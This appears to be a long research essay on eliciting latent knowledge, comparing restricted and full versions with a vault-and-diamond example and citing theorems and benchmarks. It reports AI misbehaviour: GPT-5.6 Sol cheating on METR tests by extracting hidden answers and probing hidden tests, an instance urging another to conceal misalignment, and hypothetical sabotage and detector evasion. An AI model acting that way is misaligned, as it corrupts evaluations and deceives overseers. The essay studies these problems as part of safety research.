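In the formal version, ρ is the most utility that any single decision can lose, and *k* is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of the latest data. Over *T* decisions, the goal is to fall short of an aligned system's total utility by at most O(ρ*k*√*T*), meaning some constant times ρ*k*√*T*. If the constant is 1, a wrong decision costs at most $100 in umbrellas, and retraining lags by ten nights, then the shortfall over 10,000 nights is at most 100 × 10 × 100 = $100,000,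 or $10 a night. Over 40,000 nights the average drops to $5. For a diamond worth $50 million, the same formula gives $50 billion over 10,000 nights, which is too large a bound to be useful.

Let *U*[*t*](*y*) be the expected utility if the system outputs *y* at step *t* and acts like the aligned system at every later step. After the actual decision at step *t*, this definition assumes an aligned decision at step *t* + 1, so *U*[*t*] of the actual decision equals *U*[*t* + 1] of the aligned decision that would follow it. The total shortfall is therefore a sum of single-step gaps, each no bigger than ρ. Limiting such a sum is a familiar problem in online learning, and gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, achieves a √*T* limit when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss function for neural networks isn't convex, so Christiano relies on a judgement, not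 a proof, that whatever stops gradient descent from finding the optimum should hold back the aligned and unaligned systems alike. He says he would revise this judgement if experiments contradicted it.

The derivation also assumes a perfect training signal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds a term, ρε′*T*, where ε′ is the fraction of cases on which the system still errs when training has gone as planned. For the umbrellas, with ε′ at 0.1%, this adds only about $1,000 over 10,000 nights. Unlike the first term, it grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so its average per decision never shrinks.

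Low stakes address the problem of changing inputs but not the problem of labels. Christiano imagines a world whose safeguards allow big changes only in tiny pieces, spread over thousands of days. Things could still gradually go badly wrong if people couldn't understand any of the pieces. Retraining wouldn't help, because nobody could say which decisions were bad. He expects that a good training objective will probably need something like "knowing what the model knows", which is ELK again. For supporters of the restricted problem, this is less damaging than it looks, since they only claim to cover matters that people can judge with enough effort, which for umbrellas is nearly everything.

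People worry about AI in more important settings than a vault of umbrellas, so it matters whether any valuable work is low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues try to give an example in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. In their example, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The training signal comes from debate, in which AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides who is right. Debate covers every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain the agent every *k* steps while it is in use.

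The next step is to estimate the chance of sabotage from the agent's error rate. Suppose sabotaging a piece of research takes at least *Z* bad actions, and the agent errs on a fraction ε of its actions. In a run of 500 actions, with ε = 0.1% and *Z* = 5, the chance of enough errors is about 1 in 6,000 if errors are independent. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs. But an agent that wanted to do damage could concentrate its errors in a single run, and an average error rate wouldn't rule that out. Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques.

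Their sketch also contains an extreme version of the costly-label argument. They want debate to give the same answers as a hypothetical process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge evaluate each line of debate. Nobody could run this process in practice, so they need a proof that debate approximates it. The jeweller is expensive, but the owner can send one in on a sample of nights and compare answers.

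When the stakes are high, two of the sketch's four main claims fail, the claim that a few errors are tolerable and the claim that further training can correct drift. Buhl and colleagues suggest rescuing part of the argument by applying something like the continued training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. Flag-and-review has a similar effect in the vault, where a bad plan may lose the diamond if it is carried out but only takes up a reviewer's time if it is rejected first.

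### Shutdowns that do harm, and cases nobody can label

All this assumes that the cautious default is safe. In the vault it usually is, since one more night under last year's plan does little harm. But ARC notes that in some high-stakes situations a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. An AI system that balances a power grid or controls a ventilator can't stop for four hours while somebody looks into a strange reading. A thief who learns about the default could also confuse the vault's system on purpose to make it go back to last year's plan. The owner can keep a trained crew ready to take over, but has to keep paying them, and they will get out of practice if flags are rare.

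A review can also come too late. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this problem for a plan in which AI systems research how to make later AI systems safe. If that research produces an over-optimistic assessment, developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error, which could be catastrophic. Trial and error works only when feedback arrives before mistakes do too much harm, and here the first clear feedback might be the disaster itself.

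ARC also mentions flagged cases that people can't label however long they take. Suppose the check flags a night, and the jeweller finds that the stone passes every known test. It might be the original, or a copy too good for the tests to detect. In his example of an AI-run company, Jenner suggests that if even a detailed audit can't settle what happened, people might have to treat the activity as malign, for instance by training the AI systems to avoid it. This is safe, but it also gives up any honest business that is equally hard to audit.

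Reviewers have to withhold the label rather than guess, because a wrong "yes" on such a night would favour a simulator of the jeweller, just as the ten mislabelled nights favoured a simulator of the viewer. Without a label, similar nights stay unfamiliar, and the check flags them every time.

The theorems about asking for help don't cover this situation, because in them the mentor always has an answer and the agent's performance is measured against the mentor's. An agent that learns perfectly from a jeweller who is sometimes fooled will be fooled in the same cases. This matters less for work that is easy to check, such as counting umbrellas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that hard-to-supervise tasks are pervasive in alignment research, and that handing them to AI systems will lead to more undetected, systematic errors than when people do the work. In a field like that,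 reviewers might be unable to settle a large share of the cases that reach them.

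## The case against: the restriction leaves out the inputs that matter

Critics of the restricted problem begin with the cases that reviewers can't settle, because ELK was meant for those cases. In the vault example, a person can follow some action sequences from start to finish, but Christiano and colleagues expect many others to be far too complicated for that. The complicated sequences are the reason for building the system, since if the ones people can follow were enough to stop every thief, the owner could choose among them without a predictor.

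ARC's baseline leaves out complicated plans because its labelled nights come from a weak AI whose actions people understand. The jeweller can label the result of a plan that nobody understands, as long as examining the stone is enough to judge it. But a stronger planner searches through more plans, and some of those it picks may fool the jeweller too, or cause damage long after the morning visit. The labels don't cover these plans, which are the ones the owner most needs to be warned about.

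Christiano's 2022 remark for ARC that for ELK it is "absolutely necessary to generalize OOD" is part of this argument. A flag may be enough to stop a model that is plotting against its developers, but it is much less useful to the vault's owner, who wants to know before carrying out a plan whether it is the best defence anyone has found or a theft.

Christiano and colleagues also give a less everyday example, in which AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania that people understand too poorly to tell whether it makes tiny drones meant to kill everyone. Nobody they had spoken to was content to stay in that position permanently. Optimists about AI tended to believe either that honest answers would carry over to hard questions without much trouble, or that people could make do with weaker systems, whose work splits into pieces people understand, until those systems helped find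 something better. The case for the restricted problem is close to the second view. Its supporters wouldn't trust the factory either, and would decline to build it until somebody could check it. The disagreement is about whether people can safely wait that long.

### The cost of keeping to plans that people can check

Besides honesty, Christiano and colleagues require that the model run about as fast as one trained without any safeguards, do its original job about as well, and need only a little more computation to train. They set these conditions because they expect strong incentives to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans, if such plans work very well. Someone may then deploy such a system despite the risk, and a cautious developer who can't match its performance won't have made anyone safer.

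Suppose two security companies each face 1,000 attempted thefts. The first uses only plans that its reporter can confirm are safe, and it loses 50 diamonds. The second carries out whichever plan has the best forecast and loses 70, but in 60 of those cases the thief leaves a glass copy that passes every inspection. Its record therefore shows only ten losses, and customers who compare records will prefer it. With a solution to the full problem, the second company could have found out about the copies before carrying out the plans. With the restricted version, it could have learned only that the plans were unfamiliar, which it already knew.

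The strength of this objection depends on how much better the incomprehensible plans are. Christiano and colleagues state the worry conditionally. If plans that people can check do nearly as well, a small premium or a legal requirement to audit vaults might keep the careful company in business.

People could also try to understand more plans. Christiano and colleagues consider training AI assistants to do science and teach people the results, so that people could label cases that used to be beyond them. Even assuming the assistants are honest, they may not keep up with the predictor, because gradient descent may acquire knowledge more efficiently than anything resembling science does. In their example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could easily cost far less to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A developer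 who can spend only slightly more than a reckless competitor would then have a predictor that tracks things nobody can label.

A more speculative idea is to search for the change in how people understand the world that would most improve their forecasts, and have them adopt it. In the worst case, the understanding that gives the best forecasts doesn't include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe.

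### Unfamiliar plans with a familiar explanation

Christiano responds to the worry about performance by arguing that a system can achieve superhuman results even if the diamond always has to appear on camera for an ordinary reason. Suppose the planner changes the timing of forty locks and the lighting in a dozen corridors, and for reasons nobody can reconstruct, no thief ever reaches the diamond. A detector that checks only why the diamond appears on camera would not flag this plan, because the reason is ordinary: the diamond is still there.

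Other good plans fail this test. Suppose the vault drops the diamond into a hidden shaft when a thief comes in and puts it back after the thief has gone, all between two frames of video. The diamond is safe, but it looks undisturbed because a machine carefully put it back, which is uncomfortably close to the reason a well-placed copy looks undisturbed.

ARC recognises the problem in a simpler case, where the diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped a thief, or because a thief tampered with the sensors. If the training nights include no attempted thefts, a detector that can distinguish tampering from a clever defence may also distinguish a clever defence from a quiet night, in which case it will flag the defence as readily as the tampering. ARC thinks that how far a system can go before this happens depends on how the model's internal reasoning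 is organised. Nobody can work that out from the vault example, and it may differ between models.

Christiano's reply also doesn't fit restricted ELK as defined, because the definition compares inputs and the input includes the action sequence. The forty locks make the input novel even though the diamond appears on camera for an ordinary reason. To use the reply, a supporter would have to count two nights as similar when the same mechanism produces the picture, however different the plans. That is sensible, but the bounds on the reporter's error rate hold for fresh cases drawn from the labelled distribution and don't automatically extend to cases that only share a mechanism with those cases.

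ARC hopes to approve good new plans by comparing sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and both the plate and the camera give normal readings. On a quiet night, or after a clever defence, both readings are normal because the diamond is in its place. If a thief tampered with the sensors, the readings agree because the thief faked both to match. A detector that looked for the earliest point at which the explanations of the two readings meet might approve the defence and flag the thief. As of 2022, ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is. If the idea worked, it would help the owner with plans unlike any in the training set, as the critics wanted.

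### The 2026 theorem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes the worry about novel inputs. In the causal influence diagram for their weather example, the developers and the system both see readings for temperature, rainfall and wind, but neither sees whether the sun was shining.

The key restriction is that the reward may depend only on variables that the developers observe, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward. The developers can reward the system only for agreeing with what an evaluator concludes from the readings, not for being right about the sunshine. In the formal version, the reward is 1 if the system's answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.

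Under this definition of honesty, a system has to give its best guess, not a probability, so a system that thinks there is a 60% chance the sun was shining is honest when it answers that the sun was shining.

The theorem concerns a training strategy, meaning a reward of this kind, a way of collecting data from the available distributions *S*, and a learning algorithm. If the evaluator is always right on *S* but sometimes wrong outside it, a strategy that does not distinguish between systems that do equally well on *S* may produce an evaluation simulator.

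The proof compares two aims, giving the most probable value of the sunshine and matching the evaluator. Since the evaluator makes no mistakes on *S*, the same behaviour is best for both aims there. A system that aims to match the evaluator under every distribution therefore earns as much reward on *S* as an honest system, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. On the distribution where the evaluator is wrong, that system gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

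This system can have a perfectly accurate model of the weather. Richens and Everitt, two of the co-authors, proved earlier that in almost all suitable environments, a system that performs nearly optimally under every change of circumstances must have learned a nearly accurate causal model. Greater capability therefore makes the system's knowledge of the sunshine more accurate, but doesn't make the system any more likely to report it.

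The result depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, the algorithm could produce either. Under this definition, the theorem is close to the claim that developers who have no reason to expect an honest system can't be sure of getting one. ARC had reached that point informally in 2021. The proof makes it more general, covering every reward computed from what developers observe and every choice of training distributions that leaves out at least one on which the evaluator errs. It doesn't give a probability that the simulator will appear, so the "impossibility" in the title should be read as meaning only that developers can't be certain of avoiding it.

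The most useful assumption to drop is indifference. The theorem wouldn't apply if developers knew that their algorithm favours honest systems over simulators, or if their feedback used the system's internals to tell the two apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a topic for future work.

Dropping other assumptions seems more likely to make matters worse. If the system and the developers didn't share one set of variables, the translation problem would return. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world, which they call overly optimistic. Their related theorem about predictable mistakes in training requires that the answer doesn't influence anything else that affects the reward. This condition fails in the vault if the planner drops a plan because of the reporter's answer and the jeweller then grades what happened.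 The proof about novel inputs doesn't need this condition.

This proof doesn't count against the restricted problem. Its simulator gives the same answers as an honest system on *S* and fails only on a distribution outside *S*, so it solves the restricted problem exactly. The theorem about predictable mistakes does apply to the restricted problem, because those mistakes occur within *S* and make the best-performing systems dishonest there.

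Friedl and colleagues also compare ELK with auctions designed to bring out bidders' private valuations. If the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object and collects the money, whereas ELK requires a system to be honest even when nothing depends on its answer. An owner who only needs answers on familiar inputs can maintain a similar incentive by continuing to check a sample of them, but can't do this for inputs that nobody can check.

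### A model that can tell what people could have labelled

A human simulator is at least predictable, since it reports what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues describe a worse possibility in an appendix on learned optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. They imagine a predictor that uses a model of the world to choose the reasoning steps it predicts will produce a low loss. The easiest way to apply ELK to such a system is to train it to answer questions as before and hope that its search leads to honest reports.

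*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses scepticism that training on cases people can label correctly would also produce honest answers on cases they can't. A sufficiently powerful model can probably infer whether an input could have appeared in training. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the photograph slips, the model can infer that a person would notice and label the night correctly, so it gets a low loss by answering that the diamond is gone. If the photograph stays up, no person could have labelled the night correctly, so it couldn't have been a training case. No answer would then have changed the loss, and a model aiming only at a low loss has no reason to prefer one. It might imitate the viewer, answer at random, or give whatever answer serves some other aim it has picked up.

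Such a model can meet the definition of restricted ELK. It could pass the jeweller's test on 3,000 fresh nights without a mistake, because all of them could have been in the training set. The flag-and-review procedure doesn't remove the problem. As reviewers settle more cases and add them to the training set, the model would treat more cases as ones that could have appeared there, and would answer those correctly. But it could still give any answer on the cases that no reviewer can settle.

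This is speculation about systems that may never exist in such a tidy form, and Christiano and colleagues presented it as preliminary. They thought learned optimizers might be easy to deal with once the translation problem was solved, or might contain most of the difficulty. They sketched two other approaches but worked out neither in detail. People could try to extract the inner model and use it themselves, or the system could supply some kind of certificate that its answers are good.

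A model might also change its behaviour without any hidden aim. ARC imagines a predictor that tries to forecast honestly but comes to believe that it is inside a simulation built to influence predictors like it. Its forecasts are reasonable in ordinary conditions, but at an important moment it concludes that the simulators are likely to interfere, and it forecasts the interference. ARC considers most failures of this type even more speculative than deceptive alignment.

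### Whether people can check less and less of the work

These objections matter more if the share of work that people can check is shrinking. One relevant measure is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes skilled people. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold a year.

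If reviewing a job takes a tenth as long as doing it, labelling 10,000 ten-hour jobs takes 10,000 hours, or about five person-years. If jobs become 17 times longer within a year, labelling the same number takes about 85 person-years. If their length doubles only every four months, it takes about 40 person-years. Either way, a labelled set that resembles the work in use soon requires much more labour.

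A time horizon doesn't measure how hard the results are to check. A computer may need seconds to verify a mathematical proof that took months to find, while a one-page strategy memo may be impossible to grade for years. A longer horizon makes labels harder to get when checking takes longer for longer tasks, but it may hardly matter otherwise.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a more direct example of checks becoming less reliable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the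 expected answer. It also put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

| What METR does with the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | (estimate far beyond the range METR trusts) |

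The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

A critic of the restricted problem can point out that these tasks were built so that testers could score them, yet the scores were still hard to interpret. If a tester misses a case of cheating, the run counts as a success, which is the same kind of wrong label that favours a simulator over a translator. A supporter can answer that METR caught a good deal of cheating, and that its trouble was too few clean runs on long tasks. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model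 cheats, so better instructions might recover some of the lost data. The evaluation shows how fragile a check can become on long tasks, but not what share of ordinary work people can still check.

The June figures describe only one model at one time. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a newer evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

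GPT-5.6 Sol showed some of the awareness that the learned-optimizer argument requires. METR observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. This isn't evidence that the model gives dishonest answers whenever nobody could check them. METR found the episode somewhat reassuring, because the bad behaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, which suggests that monitoring would also catch worse tendencies.

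METR would be more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have become better behaved or might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR doesn't think a traditional evaluation before release can tell which, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

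## The middle view: some honesty carries over from easy cases to harder ones

Supporters of the restricted problem don't rely on a reporter's answers outside the labelled distribution, and critics point out that those answers could be anything. The middle view is that a reporter trained on easy, reliably labelled cases will often stay truthful on somewhat harder ones. If so, people can gradually extend their reliance on the reporter to inputs beyond the labelled distribution, testing it at each step.

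### Why the truth might be the easiest thing to learn

The predictor learns to track the diamond before anyone trains a reporter, because this helps it predict the footage. If training favours reporters that need the least extra computation, it may favour the direct translator, which only has to look up the answer.

Christiano and colleagues warn that looking the answer up could be laborious in a future system whose concepts are very unlike people's. But today's language models learn from human writing, and there is evidence that they represent truth in an accessible form. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's internal states encode true answers even when its outputs are unreliable, and that models represent truth and falsehood linearly, so a linear probe can tell them apart. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations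 (the numbers it computes while processing a text) by a weight and adds up the results.

A linear probe is too small to contain a model of how a person reasons. If it answers hard questions correctly, the predictor must already have computed nearly everything needed to answer them. But the predictor may also have computed what people would believe, and a probe can read that just as easily. Training on the labelled cases can't determine whether the probe reads the correct answers or what people would believe.

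### Weak supervisors and strong models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related problem that they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label data for a larger model, and then fine-tuned the larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The small model stood in for human labellers, to test whether the larger model would do better than its teacher. In easy-to-hard generalization, by contrast, the labels are correct but cover only easy cases. The labelled distribution in restricted ELK fits the easy-to-hard setting, provided people keep mistakes out of it.

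According to a summary of this research in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, strong models consistently outperformed their weak teachers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur call the original finding somewhat surprising in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more cautious in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). He notes that Burns and colleagues sometimes improved accuracy by also training the strong model to be confident, in the hope that the truth is more salient inside the model than its teacher's mistakes are. But they found no technique that reliably improved results, which Greenblatt takes as some evidence that no general technique will be robust. He thinks "what humans think" is very likely to be more salient than the truth in models that learned from human writing, and in models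 that learned to predict measurements people or machines often tamper with.

He therefore recommends working on special cases whose structure a technique can exploit, and measurement tampering is his main example. The weak supervisor is a person with measurements that are good enough to judge the outcome unless something interferes with them, so innocent mistakes aren't a concern. Tampering also has two properties that might help to expose it:

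- Failed attempts tend to leave evidence. If a thief fools one camera and not the other, the footage is inconsistent. If a plan simply guards the diamond badly, both cameras show an empty pedestal.
- Sensors agree for a different reason after a successful tampering than on an ordinary night, which is the difference ARC hoped to detect by comparing the camera with the pressure plate.

If a model predicts the measurements well, its internals may reflect both differences, and a probe could find them there. Greenblatt knows of no particular reason for these properties to disappear in models for which predicting measurements is very salient. He concedes that the properties are fuzzy, and that the team hasn't found a definition of tampering precise enough to determine whether a given dataset has this structure.

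Readers of the post raised a different problem. Lowering an AI system's reward whenever a detector finds tampering trains it not to tamper, but also not to get caught, and a clever enough system may learn to evade the detector instead. One participant replied that tampering may look so distinct in the model's internals that a fixed detector would keep working. Another comment in the same discussion takes the middle view, calling it "totally plausible" that people could just ask the model and generalize from data they understand, even with quite powerful models, though this might fail.

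### Redwood's tampering benchmark

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues ran some of the first experiments on these ideas in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which each case has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which they withheld during training. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, some cases are fake successes, where every measurement is positive although the outcome didn't happen.

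| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Training cases | Trusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Three checks by a computer program | 25,000 | 20% |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 11% |
| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Three traits of a rewritten text | 5,313 | 25% |
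| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 10% |

The diamond cases are short Python programs in which a protector and then a robber act on a list containing a "Diamond" object. The program checks the highest shine and hardness of any object in the list, and whether the list's description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the protector rigs the shine check and the description and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber takes the real diamond, and all three checks still pass. The researchers wrote 29 easy templates for the protector's and robber's actions, none of which lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones. Trusted cases use only the easy templates.

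GPT-4 wrote the stories, in which an AI system describes how it will make a certain profit or, sometimes, plans to deceive the auditor instead. GPT-4 also supplied the auditor's findings and the "true" answers, so those answers are one model's opinion. In the text-properties set, a language model rewrites a passage according to a list of rules, such as adding anger if the language is complex. The last rule adds joy, confident predictions and a film reference. The measurements test for those traits, which other rules can also produce. For function correctness, the trusted cases are programs of four lines or fewer.

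The researchers first fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, so that it played the role of the vault's predictor, and then tried to turn it into a detector. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one, which they call the Real vs Fake AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The supervised ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

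One baseline fine-tunes a fresh model on the trusted cases alone, which is close to training a reporter for restricted ELK and hoping that it carries over. The other trains on all the measurements as if they were true. Redwood compared these with four more elaborate techniques:

- The tampering-evidence probe learns to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases whose measurements conflict. The hope is that it also responds to successful tampering.
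- The "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, in case the fake ones look stranger than the real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure removes from the activations the direction that encodes whether all the measurements are positive, and then trains a probe on trusted cases.
- Exclusion fine-tuning withholds part of the training signal on untrusted successes.

#### How exclusion fine-tuning works

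The model predicts each measurement separately and also makes an overall prediction of whether all of them will be positive. In the diamond set, the 20,000 untrusted training cases include 8,000 real successes and 2,000 fake ones, and nobody knows which are which. Exclusion fine-tuning leaves out these 10,000 cases when training the overall prediction but still uses them to train the separate predictions. The overall prediction is trained on the remaining 15,000 cases, and the diamond really is there in all 2,500 of them where every measurement is positive.

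Suppose the model represents whether the diamond is present and, separately, whether each sensor has been tampered with. The shine check passes if the diamond is there or if somebody rigged the check. Ordinary training teaches the model to make its overall prediction yes in either situation, since three rigged checks also produce three positive measurements. With the 10,000 cases left out, training gives the model a reason to connect yes with the diamond's presence, but not with three rigged checks. It should then predict no on a fake success, as a direct translator would.

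The argument fails if the model makes the overall prediction by checking that the separate predictions are all positive. That method fits the 15,000 cases perfectly but accepts every fake success. A further experiment also suggests that the explanation is wrong. When Roger and colleagues trained only the overall prediction on the 15,000 cases, dropping the part meant to keep the tampering clues separate, the model scored 0.90 on the diamond set, compared with 0.89 for full exclusion fine-tuning.

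#### Results

| Dataset | Simple baselines | Tampering-evidence probe | Dirtiness probe | Concept erasure | Exclusion fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Beaten by all four techniques | 0.93 | 0.91 | Between 0.89 and 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Generated stories | Useless, or wrong way round | Best, but far from perfect | Somewhat worse | Somewhat worse | Poor |
| Text properties | Beaten by both probes | Notably better than baselines | Better than baselines | No gain reported | No gain reported |
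| Function correctness | Not beaten | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |

On the stories, the ceiling was nearly perfect and no technique came close to it. Roger and colleagues describe the gap on the diamond set inconsistently, as small in one place and large in another. On text properties, the best probe was well below the ceiling. On function correctness, the gap between the baselines and the ceiling was large, and no technique closed it.

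The results on the stories are the worst for the middle view. The trusted stories were easy cases, all written by GPT-4 in a simple style. Probes trained on them scored significantly below 0.5 on the harder, untrusted stories, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. Such a reporter could be right on every new easy case and still do worse than chance on harder ones. The techniques that did better had some access to the harder cases, including their measurements, but not to the true answers.

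The failure on programs is harder to interpret because the models were bad at the underlying task, and a detector can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. The models' AUROC for predicting whether all the measurements would be positive was 0.80 on programs and 0.75 on text properties, versus above 0.9 on diamonds and stories. The programs and text properties datasets also lack cases where a failed attempt leaves evidence of tampering, so they don't test Greenblatt's first property.

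On the diamond set, detectors scored about as well on types of action held out of training as on types they had seen, which suggests that what they learned wasn't tied to particular tricks, though it may have been tied to how the researchers generated the programs. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and common words with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, so the models were probably relying mostly on patterns in the data rather than earlier knowledge of code.

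These are early results with small models, from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The fake successes came from templates and prompts, not from an AI system trained to evade the detectors.

### Language models that lie for Bob

A few months later, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested easy-to-hard generalization more directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appears. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On reading questions, Bob judges that one sentence contradicts another if it contains a word like "not" or "never". They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

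The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty and labeled the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. For addition, difficulty is the size of the smaller number, and for facts about cities, smaller cities count as harder. They trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The test therefore involved both harder questions and a model that had learned to give wrong answers, and the probes' training data included neither.

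More than one reporter fits the training data, as with the labelled nights in the vault. On Alice's questions, a probe that reads the correct answer agrees with one that reads what the model is about to say. On Bob's questions, the first probe still reads the correct answer, while the second repeats Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the distance between a liar and a truth-teller each probe recovered. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was that of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions:

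recovered share = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they end in yes or no, reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training and only the change from Alice to Bob remained. Most of the additional loss on hard questions therefore came with their difficulty.

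Results varied a lot around the average. The same method recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in and on the sentiment of reviews, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On two datasets, about capital cities and authors, the figure was far below zero. Those two figures are mostly noise, because the models had barely learned Bob's errors and the floor was close to the ceiling, so small differences produced huge ratios.

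A probe's results also depend on which layer of the network it reads. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but some on later layers tracked whatever the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as the probe on the best layer. An owner without labels for the hard cases could apply the same rule, though the researchers proposed it partly because they had seen that middle layers generalize better on these models.

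Unsupervised probes, which are fitted to find a direction in the activations that behaves consistently when a statement is negated, rarely reproduced Bob's answers. They were also less accurate overall, and recovered 54% of the gap on average when fitted to easy questions. Because these probes need no labels, they can also be fitted to hard questions, but when the researchers fitted them to all the questions, the share fell to between 15% and 36%, depending on the method.

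This is better evidence for the middle view than Redwood's stories, but it tests an easier problem. The researchers made the models err by adding a simple rule to what the models had already learned, usually with only minimal changes to their weights. When the researchers retrained all of the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with minimal changes. The results also depended on prompt wording. For one model, using ten or more varied templates instead of one reduced the average across all methods from 63% to 41%.

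A more basic limit is that the probes only had to avoid copying the model's own output. In the vault, the worry is that a reporter will copy the judgement of the people who labelled its cases, but the quirky-model experiment has no mistaken labellers. Redwood's fake successes are closer to that worry, since a person who trusted the measurements would mistake them for real ones.

### Later attempts, and the study of March 2026

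One difficulty in both early experiments is that the labels fit several rules, so a single detector may not learn the intended one. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train several classifiers together so that each can learn a different rule, while all of them have to fit the labelled cases. Among the harder, unlabelled cases, the method picks those where the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. In the vault example, one classifier might end up close to a direct translator and another close to a simulator of the viewer.

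ACE needs a lower bound on how often the rules differ among the harder cases. In tests on six image and language datasets, the version that assumed at least 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. The version that assumed at least 50% did best when the true rate was 50% or more, but did badly below that. On Redwood's benchmark, Daniels and colleagues report competitive results without using the measurements on untrusted cases. It is still difficult to choose among the classifiers, and they propose doing so with a few true labels from the harder distribution. The owner could get those labels for thefts that only the jeweller can detect. For thefts that would fool the jeweller as well, the owner can't get true labels and has only a set of candidate answers and a reason to be unsure which is right.

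Other researchers have tried to recover something that a model learned to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, then recovered the word both by methods that use only the model's outputs and by methods that inspect its internals. However, a checker can confirm a single word at a glance, unlike a judgement about a complicated plan. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, so that the reporter has direct access to the model's internal states.

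The broadest recent test, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, published by Anthropic in March 2026), is less encouraging. It compared prompting methods and linear probes on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods were easy-to-hard, trained on very simple labelled statements about which of two things is larger. Others used unsupervised elicitation, which steers a model towards true answers without external labels. The researchers designed their datasets around three conditions they expect in real use.

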